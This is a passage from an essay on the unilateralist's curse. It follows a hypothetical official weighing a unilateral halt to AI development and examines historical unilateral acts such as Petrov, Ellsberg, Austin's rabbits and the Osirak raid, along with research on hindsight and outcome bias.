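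Existing laws and institutions can also guard against the mistakes of people who act alone, but deferring to national law may only move the problem from individuals to nations, because the nation most in favour of an act is the most likely to allow it. The official's order is lawful in her own country, but that does not protect the others from her error. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body that could help to fill this gap. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), laboratories would give it their most advanced models for safety testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Semafor reports that the laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if major risks were found. A company in this scheme could wait for the test results even if it were certain that its model was safe.

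### Hasn't dissent usually done good?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle of conformity might not have improved history. Much of what we now regard as progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. If Daniel Ellsberg had imagined a vote among the officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, he would probably not have leaked them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past were too deferential for other reasons. In that case, the unilateralist's curse may have moved them closer to the right amount of dissent.

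Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, add that humanity may have been lucky. Luck could explain so many successes if the outcomes depended on a common factor, such as whether scientific discoveries tend to be beneficial, because the separate gambles would then be more like a single bet that happened to succeed. If dissenters were lucky, we should follow the principle now, but if they were offsetting an excess of deference, following it could make things worse wherever that excess remains.

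A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that dissenters still face social pressure, lawsuits and lost funding, and that in most areas acting alone does much more good than harm. The post accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution, but says that their dangers are widely understood and that people with good motives cause little of the trouble there. This is a good argument against discouraging unilateral action in every area. It is less convincing for AI, where experts disagree about the danger and many of those tempted to take drastic steps sincerely want to protect everyone. One reply to the post is that new technology can do irreversible global damage, so a habit that served people well in the past could suddenly stop doing so.

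### Who gets a vote, and who gains power?

A vote among those able to act is easy to organise, but it may leave out the people whose opinions matter most. If two of the three parties able to carry out a project favour it, a vote among the three would approve it even if nearly all of the millions of people it would affect are opposed. The group may also be skewed, because people who thought the project dangerous may never have acquired the means to carry it out. This seems a serious problem for AI, where a vote among the companies that can train the most advanced systems would exclude anyone who decided that building them was too risky.

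Giving more people a vote creates other problems, because outsiders may lack the relevant facts. If the question is whether to publish a dangerous discovery, nobody can brief them without revealing it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the few who know could imagine how the others would vote if they were informed. That is better than nothing, but people who are sure they are right will probably imagine the others agreeing with them.

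The principle could also strengthen groups that are already powerful, by making it easier for their members to act together. The 2013 paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. Everyone else is better off if each boss does what he thinks best. Critics have a similar worry about the closer scrutiny of open models that OpenAI and Anthropic both want. Axios reports that these critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say it could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The official should be wary if the people urging her to conform are mainly those who would gain from it. That gives her a reason to consult more widely, but no reason to trust her own estimate more.

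### Would rational people make this mistake?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the central result depends on people naively acting on their own impressions. Suppose fifteen scientists can each publish a risky paper, publishing is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions, a harmful paper gets published 98.7% of the time. A rational scientist who favours publishing would notice that her decision matters only if the other fourteen stay silent. If they are silent because they all think the paper is harmful, she should stay silent too. But if they all reason this way, their silence gives her no evidence about the paper, and she may as well trust her own impression and publish.

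The scientists can escape this circle if each one with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time, in this case about 15%. The chance of publishing a harmful paper then falls to about 43%, while a good paper stays unpublished about 18% of the time. So rational people acting alone need not make the mistake, but they still often do. If the fifteen held a majority vote, they would choose wrongly less than 2% of the time. The objection is correct about the theory, and in practice it strengthens the case for deciding together.

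### Where institutions already do the work

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks society often manages the problem without anyone correcting their estimates. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, even if rival researchers would have dropped it, because that testing exists to catch such mistakes. Similarly, most new businesses fail, but we are better off because people keep starting them.

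These safeguards depend on past experience, so Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where experience is limited: for small chances of enormous harm, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. He named future AI as an example of all three. If he is right, the official can't assume that someone later will catch her mistake, and a company releasing a model can't assume that others will deal with any problems.

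### When people share their mistakes

All the figures in the table assume independent errors, but people who work on AI read the same papers, use the same benchmarks and talk to each other, and shared errors weaken the curse. If five people's errors were identical, they would all act or all refrain, and the chance that they would take the act worth −1 would be 15.9%, the same as for one person. If half of the variation in each person's error were common to all five, the chance that at least one of them would act would be about 41%, compared with 57.8% when the errors are independent.

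Shared errors also weaken remedies such as voting and averaging estimates, because five people with identical errors gain nothing from either. A comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a hypothetical population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru. An action the guru favours then appears to have overwhelming support, although only one person has thought about it. If the remaining 10% follow many different teachers and all reach the opposite conclusion, their agreement may be better evidence. The comment recommends that people form their opinions separately and combine them before acting.

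The official should therefore find out how her colleagues reached their opinions before deciding how much to defer to them. If all four relied on the same reassuring report, she has only one opposing judgement to consider, and she can check the report herself. If they examined different systems with different methods and each concluded that a halt was unnecessary, she has much more reason to think that she is wrong.

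## What do past unilateral interventions show?

People who expect vindication often point to others who acted alone and were later thanked. The official might think of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile alarm in 1983, or Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971. Her colleagues might cite counterexamples such as Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, or the governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 without UN Security Council authorisation.

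Opinion on some other cases is divided or has reversed. The physicist Theodore Hall passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union in 1944, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille infected French rabbits with a lethal virus in 1952, and Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. In all seven cases, it matters what the people who acted knew, what else they could have done, who bore the risk, and whether anyone could undo the act. Popular accounts are often wrong about at least one of these.

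### Passing on information

On 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the satellites used to detect American missile launches, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. The computer reported five incoming missiles, and he had about ten minutes to decide whether to believe it. Russia Matters notes that he spent most of his working time refining the system's software, so he knew its weaknesses unusually well. He also thought it odd that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He told his superiors the alarm was false, though he said later that he had not been sure.

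Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts the popular claim that this prevented a nuclear war in an article for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command centres would have assessed it. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. Even if none had, Soviet leaders would at most have readied their forces to retaliate, because the Soviet Union did not plan to launch missiles on a warning alone. They would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

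Podvig still thinks that Petrov made a good and courageous call. Petrov did not know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm, and nobody knows now. He was right that the alarm was false, but it is doubtful that he saved the world. If Podvig is right, the call was also less risky than people imagine, because if the missiles had been real, other officers could have corrected Petrov and the Soviet Union could still have retaliated. He acted alone only in a weak sense, since his job was to report his assessment. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log, and he received public honours only after the story emerged in the 1990s.

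Ellsberg acted much more deliberately. As an analyst, he had worked on a classified 7,000-page history of American decisions about Vietnam, later known as the Pentagon Papers. After reading it, he concluded that successive presidents had misled the public about the war. He tried to get several senators to release the documents. When none would, he gave them to the *New York Times*, except for the volumes on peace negotiations, which he held back to avoid disrupting the talks. The government got a court order to stop publication, but the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers about two weeks later. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed the charges in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary at his psychiatrist's office.

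The leak was irreversible, but it left decisions about the war with the president, Congress and the voters, who now knew more. Ellsberg hoped to shorten the war, but it is hard to show that he did, because American troops stayed until 1973. Most people who approve of him today do so because they think the public was entitled to the truth. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case before the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. Ellsberg could not have known in 1971 whether publication would harm national security, but he had read the documents and removed the part he thought most dangerous.

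Hall also disclosed secrets for what he thought was the common good. He was 19 and working at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In October 1944 he approached Soviet agents and began giving them information about the plutonium bomb. He later said he had feared what the United States might do after the war if it alone had such weapons. He could hardly have consulted his colleagues without giving himself away. More senior people had raised the same concern openly, including the physicist Niels Bohr, who urged Roosevelt and Churchill that year to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and seek joint control of it. Both leaders refused. Hall therefore did in secret something close to what the leaders with authority over the bomb had just considered and rejected.

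The Soviet Union tested a near copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. How much Hall contributed is uncertain because another Los Alamos physicist, Klaus Fuchs, had supplied much of the same information. The historian David Holloway estimated that Soviet spying as a whole saved the Soviet program a year or two. Hall's case resembles that of Talbert's two assassins, whose separate contributions nobody can determine.

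The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, and most people learned of his spying only when the United States released decoded Soviet cables in 1995. In 1997, he defended himself by suggesting that without a Soviet bomb, the United States might have dropped atomic bombs on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. If he had helped to prevent that, he said, he was content to have changed history. But a Soviet bomb may also have made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, which began a war that killed millions. Hall admitted that he had been mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state he had helped to arm.

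Ellsberg disclosed his information publicly, so the officials he accused could answer him in court, in Congress and in the press. Because Hall told one foreign government and hid this from his own, the American public didn't know about his choice for half a century and could not debate it or take precautions against it.

### A few rabbits and then a virus

Austin is a less clear example of the unilateralist's curse than Bostrom and colleagues suggest. Five domestic rabbits arrived with the first British settlers in 1788. *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions* (Peacock and Abbott, 2013) collects nearly 300 records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits before 1900, more than 90 of them from before Austin's release. Most of the releases on the mainland failed. Peacock and Abbott think predators were the main reason, especially quolls,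 which are cat-sized marsupials.

Seventy years of experience suggested that rabbits would stay where people put them or die out, so Austin was not ignoring the example of neighbours who had all wisely held back. Cooke and Munday quote a warning that the local newspaper printed when his animals arrived, but it was about his hares, which died of heat within a fortnight. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". If he did, many settlers would have agreed.

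Austin's rabbits were partly wild, whereas most earlier imports had been domestic. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) compared the genes of 187 rabbits from Australia, New Zealand, France, Britain and several domestic breeds. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single group that spans the continent and traces back to the part of England where Austin was born. Alves and colleagues think their wild ancestry made Austin's rabbits better suited to the bush. Cooke and Munday are more cautious because there are large gaps in the genetic samples. They also point out that settlers carried rabbits well ahead of their natural spread. Austin gave some to other landowners, two of whom took theirs 270 km north.

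The rabbits advanced by about 100 km a year, the fastest spread of any introduced mammal on record. The National Museum of Australia puts today's population at 150 million or more. According to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release with pindone*, rabbits harm 322 threatened species and cost farming more than A$200 million a year. Austin's decision was more defensible, given what he could have known, than his reputation suggests. The strongest criticism on that basis is that he released a new kind of rabbit, mainly for hunting, when he could not reverse the release.

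Attempts to undo his mistake led Australian scientists to myxomatosis, a viral disease that is mild in some American rabbits but kills nearly all European ones. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* describes how they tested in the 1930s whether it was lethal and whether it infected other species, and then ran field trials, which failed because the disease hardly spread. In the wet summer of 1950–51, mosquitoes carried it from trial sites across much of south-eastern Australia, and it killed perhaps tens of millions of rabbits.

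Armand-Delille, a French physician and bacteriologist, saw the situation differently from his neighbours and did not consult them. In June 1952 he inoculated two rabbits with the myxoma virus on his estate at Maillebois, west of Paris. Ashworth (2022) writes that this was illegal and that he apparently thought the disease would stay within his boundaries. It spread beyond the estate, and Amusing Planet's *Paul-Félix Armand-Delille* (2024) mentions an infected rabbit found 50 km away. Jacotot and Vallée, who investigated at the time, heard in early October that wild rabbits around Rambouillet were dying in large numbers. Ashworth writes that the disease killed 90% of the rabbits in France within two years.

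Unlike Austin, Armand-Delille had a clear warning available. Mosquitoes had spread the same virus over a vast area only eighteen months earlier. As a bacteriologist, he could have found this out, so his failure resembles that of the mayor who didn't call the weather service.

People who agreed about the facts judged him differently, depending largely on whether rabbits helped or harmed them. Farmers and foresters were delighted, because rabbits ate their crops and young trees. Hunters lost their game, and Amusing Planet reports that about a third of France's domestic rabbits died in the first year, which was a heavy loss for breeders. A court fined him 5,000 francs in January 1955, and in June 1956 he received a gold medal for his achievement. Scientific American's *The Rabbit Plague* had already called the disease a blessing in Australia and a calamity in Europe.

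The act also took the decision away from other countries. British officials were still debating whether to introduce myxomatosis when dead rabbits appeared on an estate in Kent in September 1953. *Myxomatosis* (Bartrip, 2008) identifies a person who may have brought it from France on purpose. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* describes how the disease left less prey for the Iberian lynx, a rare predator that depends on rabbits. According to *Simultaneous detection of classic and natural recombinant myxoma virus strains*, new strains that infect hares have been spreading in Europe since 2018. The people who awarded the medal in 1956 could not have taken these strains into account.

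### Iraq in 1981 and 2003

Israel's leaders believed that Iraq would use Osirak, a research reactor it had bought from France, to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. They chose to bomb the reactor before it contained fuel, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Iranians Global.

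The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack twelve days later. Its *Resolution 487 (1981)* noted that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, that the inspectors were satisfied, and that Israel had not joined the treaty. It also held that Israel owed Iraq redress.

Israel had alternatives to bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981. France had pledged to shut the reactor down if Iraq misused it, and *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (Daragahi, 2021) reports on documents that describe secret French plans to keep Iraq from getting a bomb. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq's weapons programme and may have hastened it. Arms Control Wonk (2005) checked his sources and agreed. Iraqi scientists unanimously said that the reactor was not part of a secret weapons programme, and inspectors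 could have detected either way of using it for one. But Iraq later hid a weapons programme from inspectors for years, so Israel's distrust of inspections was not foolish.

Opinion of Israel's 1981 strike became more favourable after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Bill Clinton said years later that the strike, "in retrospect, was a really good thing", because it had kept Saddam Hussein from developing nuclear power. Farley writes in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear* that the raid became "respectable", which probably made it easier for the United States and others to consider preventive attacks.

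Research based on Iraqi sources has since undermined Clinton's reason for approving. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. By 1991, when war interrupted the programme, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, explains that Iraq had wanted Osirak mainly for the know-how, which it could have used later in a reactor without inspections. The Israeli view could still be partly right, because Iraq might eventually have built that other reactor. Israel's leaders were right that Iraq was dangerous, but they seem to have misjudged how it would respond to the attack.

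In 2003 the United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that they said it was hiding. They had failed to get the Security Council's approval. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 without finding such weapons. Their head, Hans Blix, said in early March that they needed months to finish. The invasion began less than two weeks later. A large American-led team then searched Iraq, found no stockpiles, and concluded that the country had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

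Tony Blair, the British prime minister, appealed directly to later vindication. He told the United States Congress in July 2003 that if he and his allies were wrong about the weapons, they would still have removed a brutal regime, and "that is something I am confident history will forgive". He added that history would not forgive them if the threat was real and they had hesitated. Blair was comparing two mistakes, much as the official's table of regrets does. His comparison has the same weakness as her first table, because it omits the possibility that an invasion removes the regime and leads to years of civil war.

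The British inquiry into the Iraq War, chaired by John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options and had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. Tony Blair had said that nobody could have known in advance the difficulties that followed the invasion. Chilcot answered, "We do not agree that hindsight is required", because officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal conflict and regional instability beforehand.

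More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, who had no say in the decision, died violently in the years after the invasion. Withdrawing troops could not restore the state the coalition had dismantled. About seven in ten Americans thought the invasion was the right decision when it began, but fifteen years later more called it wrong than right. Blair still maintains that the world is better off without Saddam Hussein. Even if he is right, that would not answer Chilcot's criticism of how he made the decision.

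### What separates the cases

| Case | What could others still do? | Could anyone undo it? | What did the choice rely on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Superiors could overrule him | Yes, quickly | The alarm was false |
| Ellsberg | Courts, Congress and voters could respond | No, but it fixed no policy | The documents showed that officials had misled the public |
| Hall | Very little, since almost nobody knew | No | A Soviet bomb would make the world safer |
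| Austin | Hunt or fence out the rabbits | No | Rabbits would do little harm |
| Armand-Delille | Try to protect their own rabbits | No | The disease would stay on his estate |
| Israel, 1981 | Condemn it, or rebuild in secret | The reactor, but not Iraq's reaction | Iraq was building a bomb and the raid would stop it |
| Iraq, 2003 | Oppose it, but not finish the inspections first | No | The weapons existed and a stable state would follow |

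The two widely approved acts, Petrov's refusal to endorse an alarm and Ellsberg's disclosure to the public, both left other people able to examine what had been done and reach a different conclusion. They support the idea that refusals and disclosures turn out better because they leave others free to decide, but not all refusals and disclosures do so. Hall's disclosure left the people it affected less able to decide, because it was secret and went to only one side. A refusal can also take a decision away from others, as a veto does.

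The disasters fit the suggested pattern of irreversible acts based on a confident forecast, though Austin's fits only partly, because any confidence he had was ordinary for his time and had some evidence behind it. Armand-Delille fits the pattern better, and he received a medal. Ellsberg's leak was as irreversible as any act in the table. Irreversibility therefore seems to matter most when an act imposes a result, as releasing a virus does, and less when an act only adds to what people know.

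The cases also differ in what each person had to be right about. Petrov and Ellsberg relied mainly on facts that already existed and that they were unusually well placed to judge. Hall and the Israeli government also had to predict how a rival state would behave over the following years, which they had no special ability to do. The decision to invade Iraq depended on both kinds of claim. Whether the weapons existed was a question of present fact, but the coalition invaded while inspectors were still checking. Petrov had ten minutes and could not wait for more evidence, but Blair and his allies could have waited for evidence that would have been extremely valuable.

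Personal courage doesn't separate the good cases from the rest. Ellsberg risked life in prison, but Hall took a comparable risk, and the United States executed two other people for atomic spying in 1953. The Decembrists Nagel discusses were brave too, and their soldiers suffered when the revolt failed. Accepting personal risk may show sincerity, but it doesn't help the other people who bear the risk.

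The official's halt is a mixed case by these standards. Her successors could cancel it, which no one could do with the rabbits. But its success depends on how rival countries react, and she is no better placed to predict that than Israel's leaders were in 1981. If she has seen the safety team's unpublished warning and it contains nothing dangerous, she could act more like Ellsberg and release it. Her colleagues and the public could then check whether she is right about the systems before anyone stops an industry.

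### Why seven cases cannot give a success rate

The two successes, two disasters and three disputed cases were chosen to illustrate approval, disaster and dispute, so their proportions are not evidence of how often acting alone works. A different list could have had six successes or six failures.

We could learn very little about the success rate even from a random sample of this size. If two of seven interventions drawn at random from all those in history were successes, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 4% to 71%. The count would also depend on how success is defined. Petrov's case is a success if his belief only had to be true, but perhaps not if he had to prevent a war.

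Famous cases are also unusual. Rabbit releases before 1859 seemed nearly harmless and Austin's ended in catastrophe, so knowing about only one or the other would give a misleading view of the practice. Podvig notes that false alarms happened all the time in the Cold War, yet hardly anyone can name another officer who handled one. People also tend to overlook acts that others soon reversed, such as the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023. Nearly all judgements of past interventions are limited by selective memory and by not knowing what would otherwise have happened.

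A proper comparison would include people who could have acted and did not. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* does something like this by surveying cases in which countries bombed nuclear facilities or only considered doing so. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but held back. But Braut-Hegghammer counted arguably only three targeted attacks on nuclear infrastructure up to 2011, in occupied Norway, Iraq and Syria, so even a complete list is too short to yield a reliable success rate. She also expects the effects to depend on how advanced the programme is. A strike may discourage a country that has barely started, but if the country can already make its own nuclear fuel, a strike may lead it to build a bomb sooner.

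The seven cases are not independent either. Australia released a virus to kill the descendants of Austin's rabbits, and Armand-Delille later used the same virus. Iraq began its weapons programme in earnest after the Osirak raid and then hid it from inspectors, which was one reason so many governments believed in 2003 that it was hiding weapons again.

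## How far can judgements made after the event be trusted?

Everyone who judges Austin's rabbits or the invasion of Iraq already knows how they turned out. The official hopes later judges will vindicate her, but they will also know how her halt turned out, and this knowledge can distort their judgement in at least two ways. Hindsight bias leads people who know a result to overestimate how predictable it was. Outcome bias leads them to rate a decision by its result even when the result gives no new information about the decision's quality. A judge with only outcome bias estimates the odds correctly but still thinks less of the decision because it went badly.

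### The odds look different afterwards

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group learned only that there were four possible endings. Four other groups each read that a different ending had happened, so most of these students were misinformed. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account. In one version of the experiment, students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%.

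Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events and 80 to 100 students each time. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that something happened gave it a higher probability than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. What they had read also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave this much less weight.

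Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students guessed the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and they made nearly the same error. A historian who tries to be fair to the official by imagining what she could have known may therefore credit her with foresight that comes only from knowing the outcome. The official's colleagues may also misremember their own opinions. People who made predictions before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972 later recalled being more confident than they had been about the events they believed had happened.

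Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online record of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues found the bias again in 2021 with 890 participants. The other two attempts failed, and Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original experiment does not replicate well. The size of the effect in Fischhoff's own set-up is therefore uncertain, but newer experiments with different stories have found the same kind of shift.

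### Rating a decision by its result

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the odds in order to isolate outcome bias. In one case, a 55-year-old man has heart pain that stops him working. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Twenty students rated this decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

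Each student saw both versions, separated by other cases, and often gave them the same rating. When the two ratings differed, the successful decision usually got the higher one. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, although all seven had shown the bias.

A doctor might know something that the story leaves out, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take either $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, their rating still depended on how the gamble would have turned out. They rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

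In another experiment, the bias led people to trust the worse decision-maker. Students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck whose mix of colours nobody knew, and then switched to an ordinary deck. A red card suggested that the unknown deck was favourable, so switching made sense after a black card but not after a red one. The classmate who lost the first draw had therefore chosen better than the one who won it. But 13 students became more willing to let the winner decide for them again and only one became less willing, while three became more willing to let the loser decide again and 12 became less willing. If the official's halt turned out well by luck, people could similarly trust her more than she deserved, just when she was considering another halt.

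Baron and Hershey's first experiment was small, but later studies have found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations. Lewis and Simmons (2019) list studies that found the same tendency in judgements about business, finance, military decisions and public safety.

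### Careless people with different luck

Much of the disagreement about moral luck starts from the assumption that most people blame an unlucky person more than an equally careless lucky one. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), tested this with a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the telephone. In one version she returns to find him drowned, and in the other he is standing where she left him. Among 196 people who each read only one version, those who read that the boy died judged the mother more harshly. But when 95 others read both versions, most judged the two mothers alike. A second story, about a toymaker who fails to test his paint for lead, gave similar results.

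| Share of people who judged the lucky and unlucky person alike | Bath (95 people) | Toymaker (320 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | 89% | 89% |
| How blameworthy the person was | 87% | 83% |
| How permissible the act was | 96% | 90% |
| How much punishment the person deserved | 64% | 55% |

The row on permissibility matters most for the official, because she wants to show that signing is permissible. Outcomes affected people's answers about permissibility less than any other answers. Even among people who saw only one version, the effect was not statistically significant in either story. This suggests that the first step of her argument has less support in common sense than it seems to, though it doesn't prove that permissibility is independent of outcomes.

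People who see only one version seem to judge the unlucky mother more harshly largely because they think the accident was more likely. In a further study of 566 people, those who read that the boy drowned put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he was safe. The first group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have known about the danger, though they did not think she had known more about it.

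Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), examined this explanation in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she spends the flood-barrier money on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden flood kills a worker and his two children. People who read the second version thought a flood had been more foreseeable, and therefore thought the farmer more negligent and more to blame. When Kneer and Skoczeń controlled for these beliefs, the outcome had no clear remaining effect on blame, but about two thirds of its effect on punishment remained.

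This kind of statistical adjustment can't prove what caused what, so the researchers also tried to change the beliefs directly. In one experiment, everyone read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. Participants then gave similar estimates of the risk and of the farmer's negligence whether or not they read about the flood. The effect of the outcome on blame fell by about half, from 0.70 to 0.38 standard deviations. The remaining effect may still be partly hindsight, because more than half of the participants put the chance above the expert's 5%. It may also show that some people really think causing a death makes a person more blameworthy.

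*They should have known better* reports two studies of a driver. In both, the outcome had only a slight effect on blame, mostly by changing how negligent people thought the driver had been, but a large effect on punishment. The evidence therefore supports the view that much of the influence of outcomes on blame comes from mistaken beliefs about what was foreseeable. It is less clear how far this applies to the official, who would be deliberately imposing a risk on millions because she thinks it is right, whereas the people in these stories were careless about a risk to a few others.

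### When a result is evidence

A judge who takes results into account is not always biased. Baron and Hershey point out that a result can be evidence about what the decision-maker knew, if the judge doesn't already have that information. Suppose the official relied on a secret file, and a later judge thinks it equally likely that the file was strong or flimsy. If it was strong, there was a 60% chance that an inquiry would find the halted systems dangerous, and if it was flimsy, a 20% chance. The inquiry finds that they were dangerous. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the file was strong is now

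(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%.

If the inquiry had found nothing, the figure would have fallen to 33%. The judge is right to think better or worse of her decision in these cases. But if the government publishes the file, the judge can see how strong it was, and the result adds much less information.

Knowing the outcome may still add something, because people can misread evidence even when they have all of it. The philosopher Brian Hedden has argued that so-called hindsight bias is often rational. If something happens that a judge thought unlikely, that is some reason to suspect that the judge underestimated how strongly the earlier evidence pointed to it. This is a good argument that learning from results is sometimes justified, but it doesn't excuse Baron and Hershey's students, who knew the exact odds of the gamble.

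When disasters are rare, a good result is usually weak evidence that a decision was sound. Suppose a careful laboratory has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, a reckless one has a 5% chance, and a judge initially thinks a particular laboratory is equally likely to be either. A disaster would lower the probability that it is careful from 50% to about 17%, but a year without one would raise it only to 51%. A company that releases a powerful model without incident has therefore shown very little about whether it took a reasonable risk.

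### The dissenters nobody remembers

Even a judge who avoids both biases can only work with recorded cases. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors in Vienna to wash their hands, and his colleagues mostly rejected his explanation. Medical students learn about him but not about the many other doctors who defied their colleagues and were wrong. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by emphasising the forces that won and playing down the others.

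Histories can be very misleading when they cover successes more often than failures. Suppose that 1,000 people defy expert opinion and 50 of them turn out to be right. If historians write about 80% of those who were right and 2% of those who were wrong, readers will hear of 40 successes and 19 failures. They will think that dissenters are right about two thirds of the time, when the true figure is 5%. Reading more history selected in the same way would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

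People remember failures that cause a catastrophe, but they are most likely to forget false alarms and reckless acts that happened to do no harm. Baron and Hershey remark that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. People might therefore never properly examine a halt that was a bad gamble but had no obvious ill effects.

### Disasters that did not happen

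Judges also need to know what would have happened if the person had not acted. Baron and Hershey could tell their students how the gamble would have turned out, but nobody can say what would have happened without a halt. Even the odds are hard to establish for an event that happens only once. Fischhoff notes that nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or that it was 98.6%. We can rule out only an estimate of 100%, because no such war occurred.

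Prevention makes this problem worse, because success and needless worry can look the same. Suppose there was a 10% chance that one of the systems in training would have caused a catastrophe, and that the official's halt was certain to stop it. Six quiet months would then be no evidence either way, and the probability that the danger was real would still be 10%. If the halt would have prevented only four out of five such catastrophes, the quiet months are slight evidence that there was no danger:

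(0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.08 / 0.98 = 8.2%.

The absence of a disaster afterwards cannot raise the figure above 10% in either case. It does not prove that the halt worked, as her supporters might claim, or that she panicked, as her critics might.

People disagreed afterwards about whether the Year 2000 computer bug had been a serious danger. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing these programs, which is usually estimated to have cost hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people decided the danger had been a myth, while many of the engineers thought their work had prevented serious failures.

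The economist John Quiggin has argued that much of the spending on the Year 2000 bug was unnecessary. Some countries, and many schools and small businesses, prepared little and still had few serious problems, which suggests that they could often wait and fix whatever broke. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the problem, replies that the repairs removed real faults. Countries that started late could also benefit from software that suppliers had already corrected for other customers. Some faults were missed, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them wrong results in a test for Down's syndrome. Both sides are probably partly right, since the most important systems could have needed repair even if much of the other work was wasteful.

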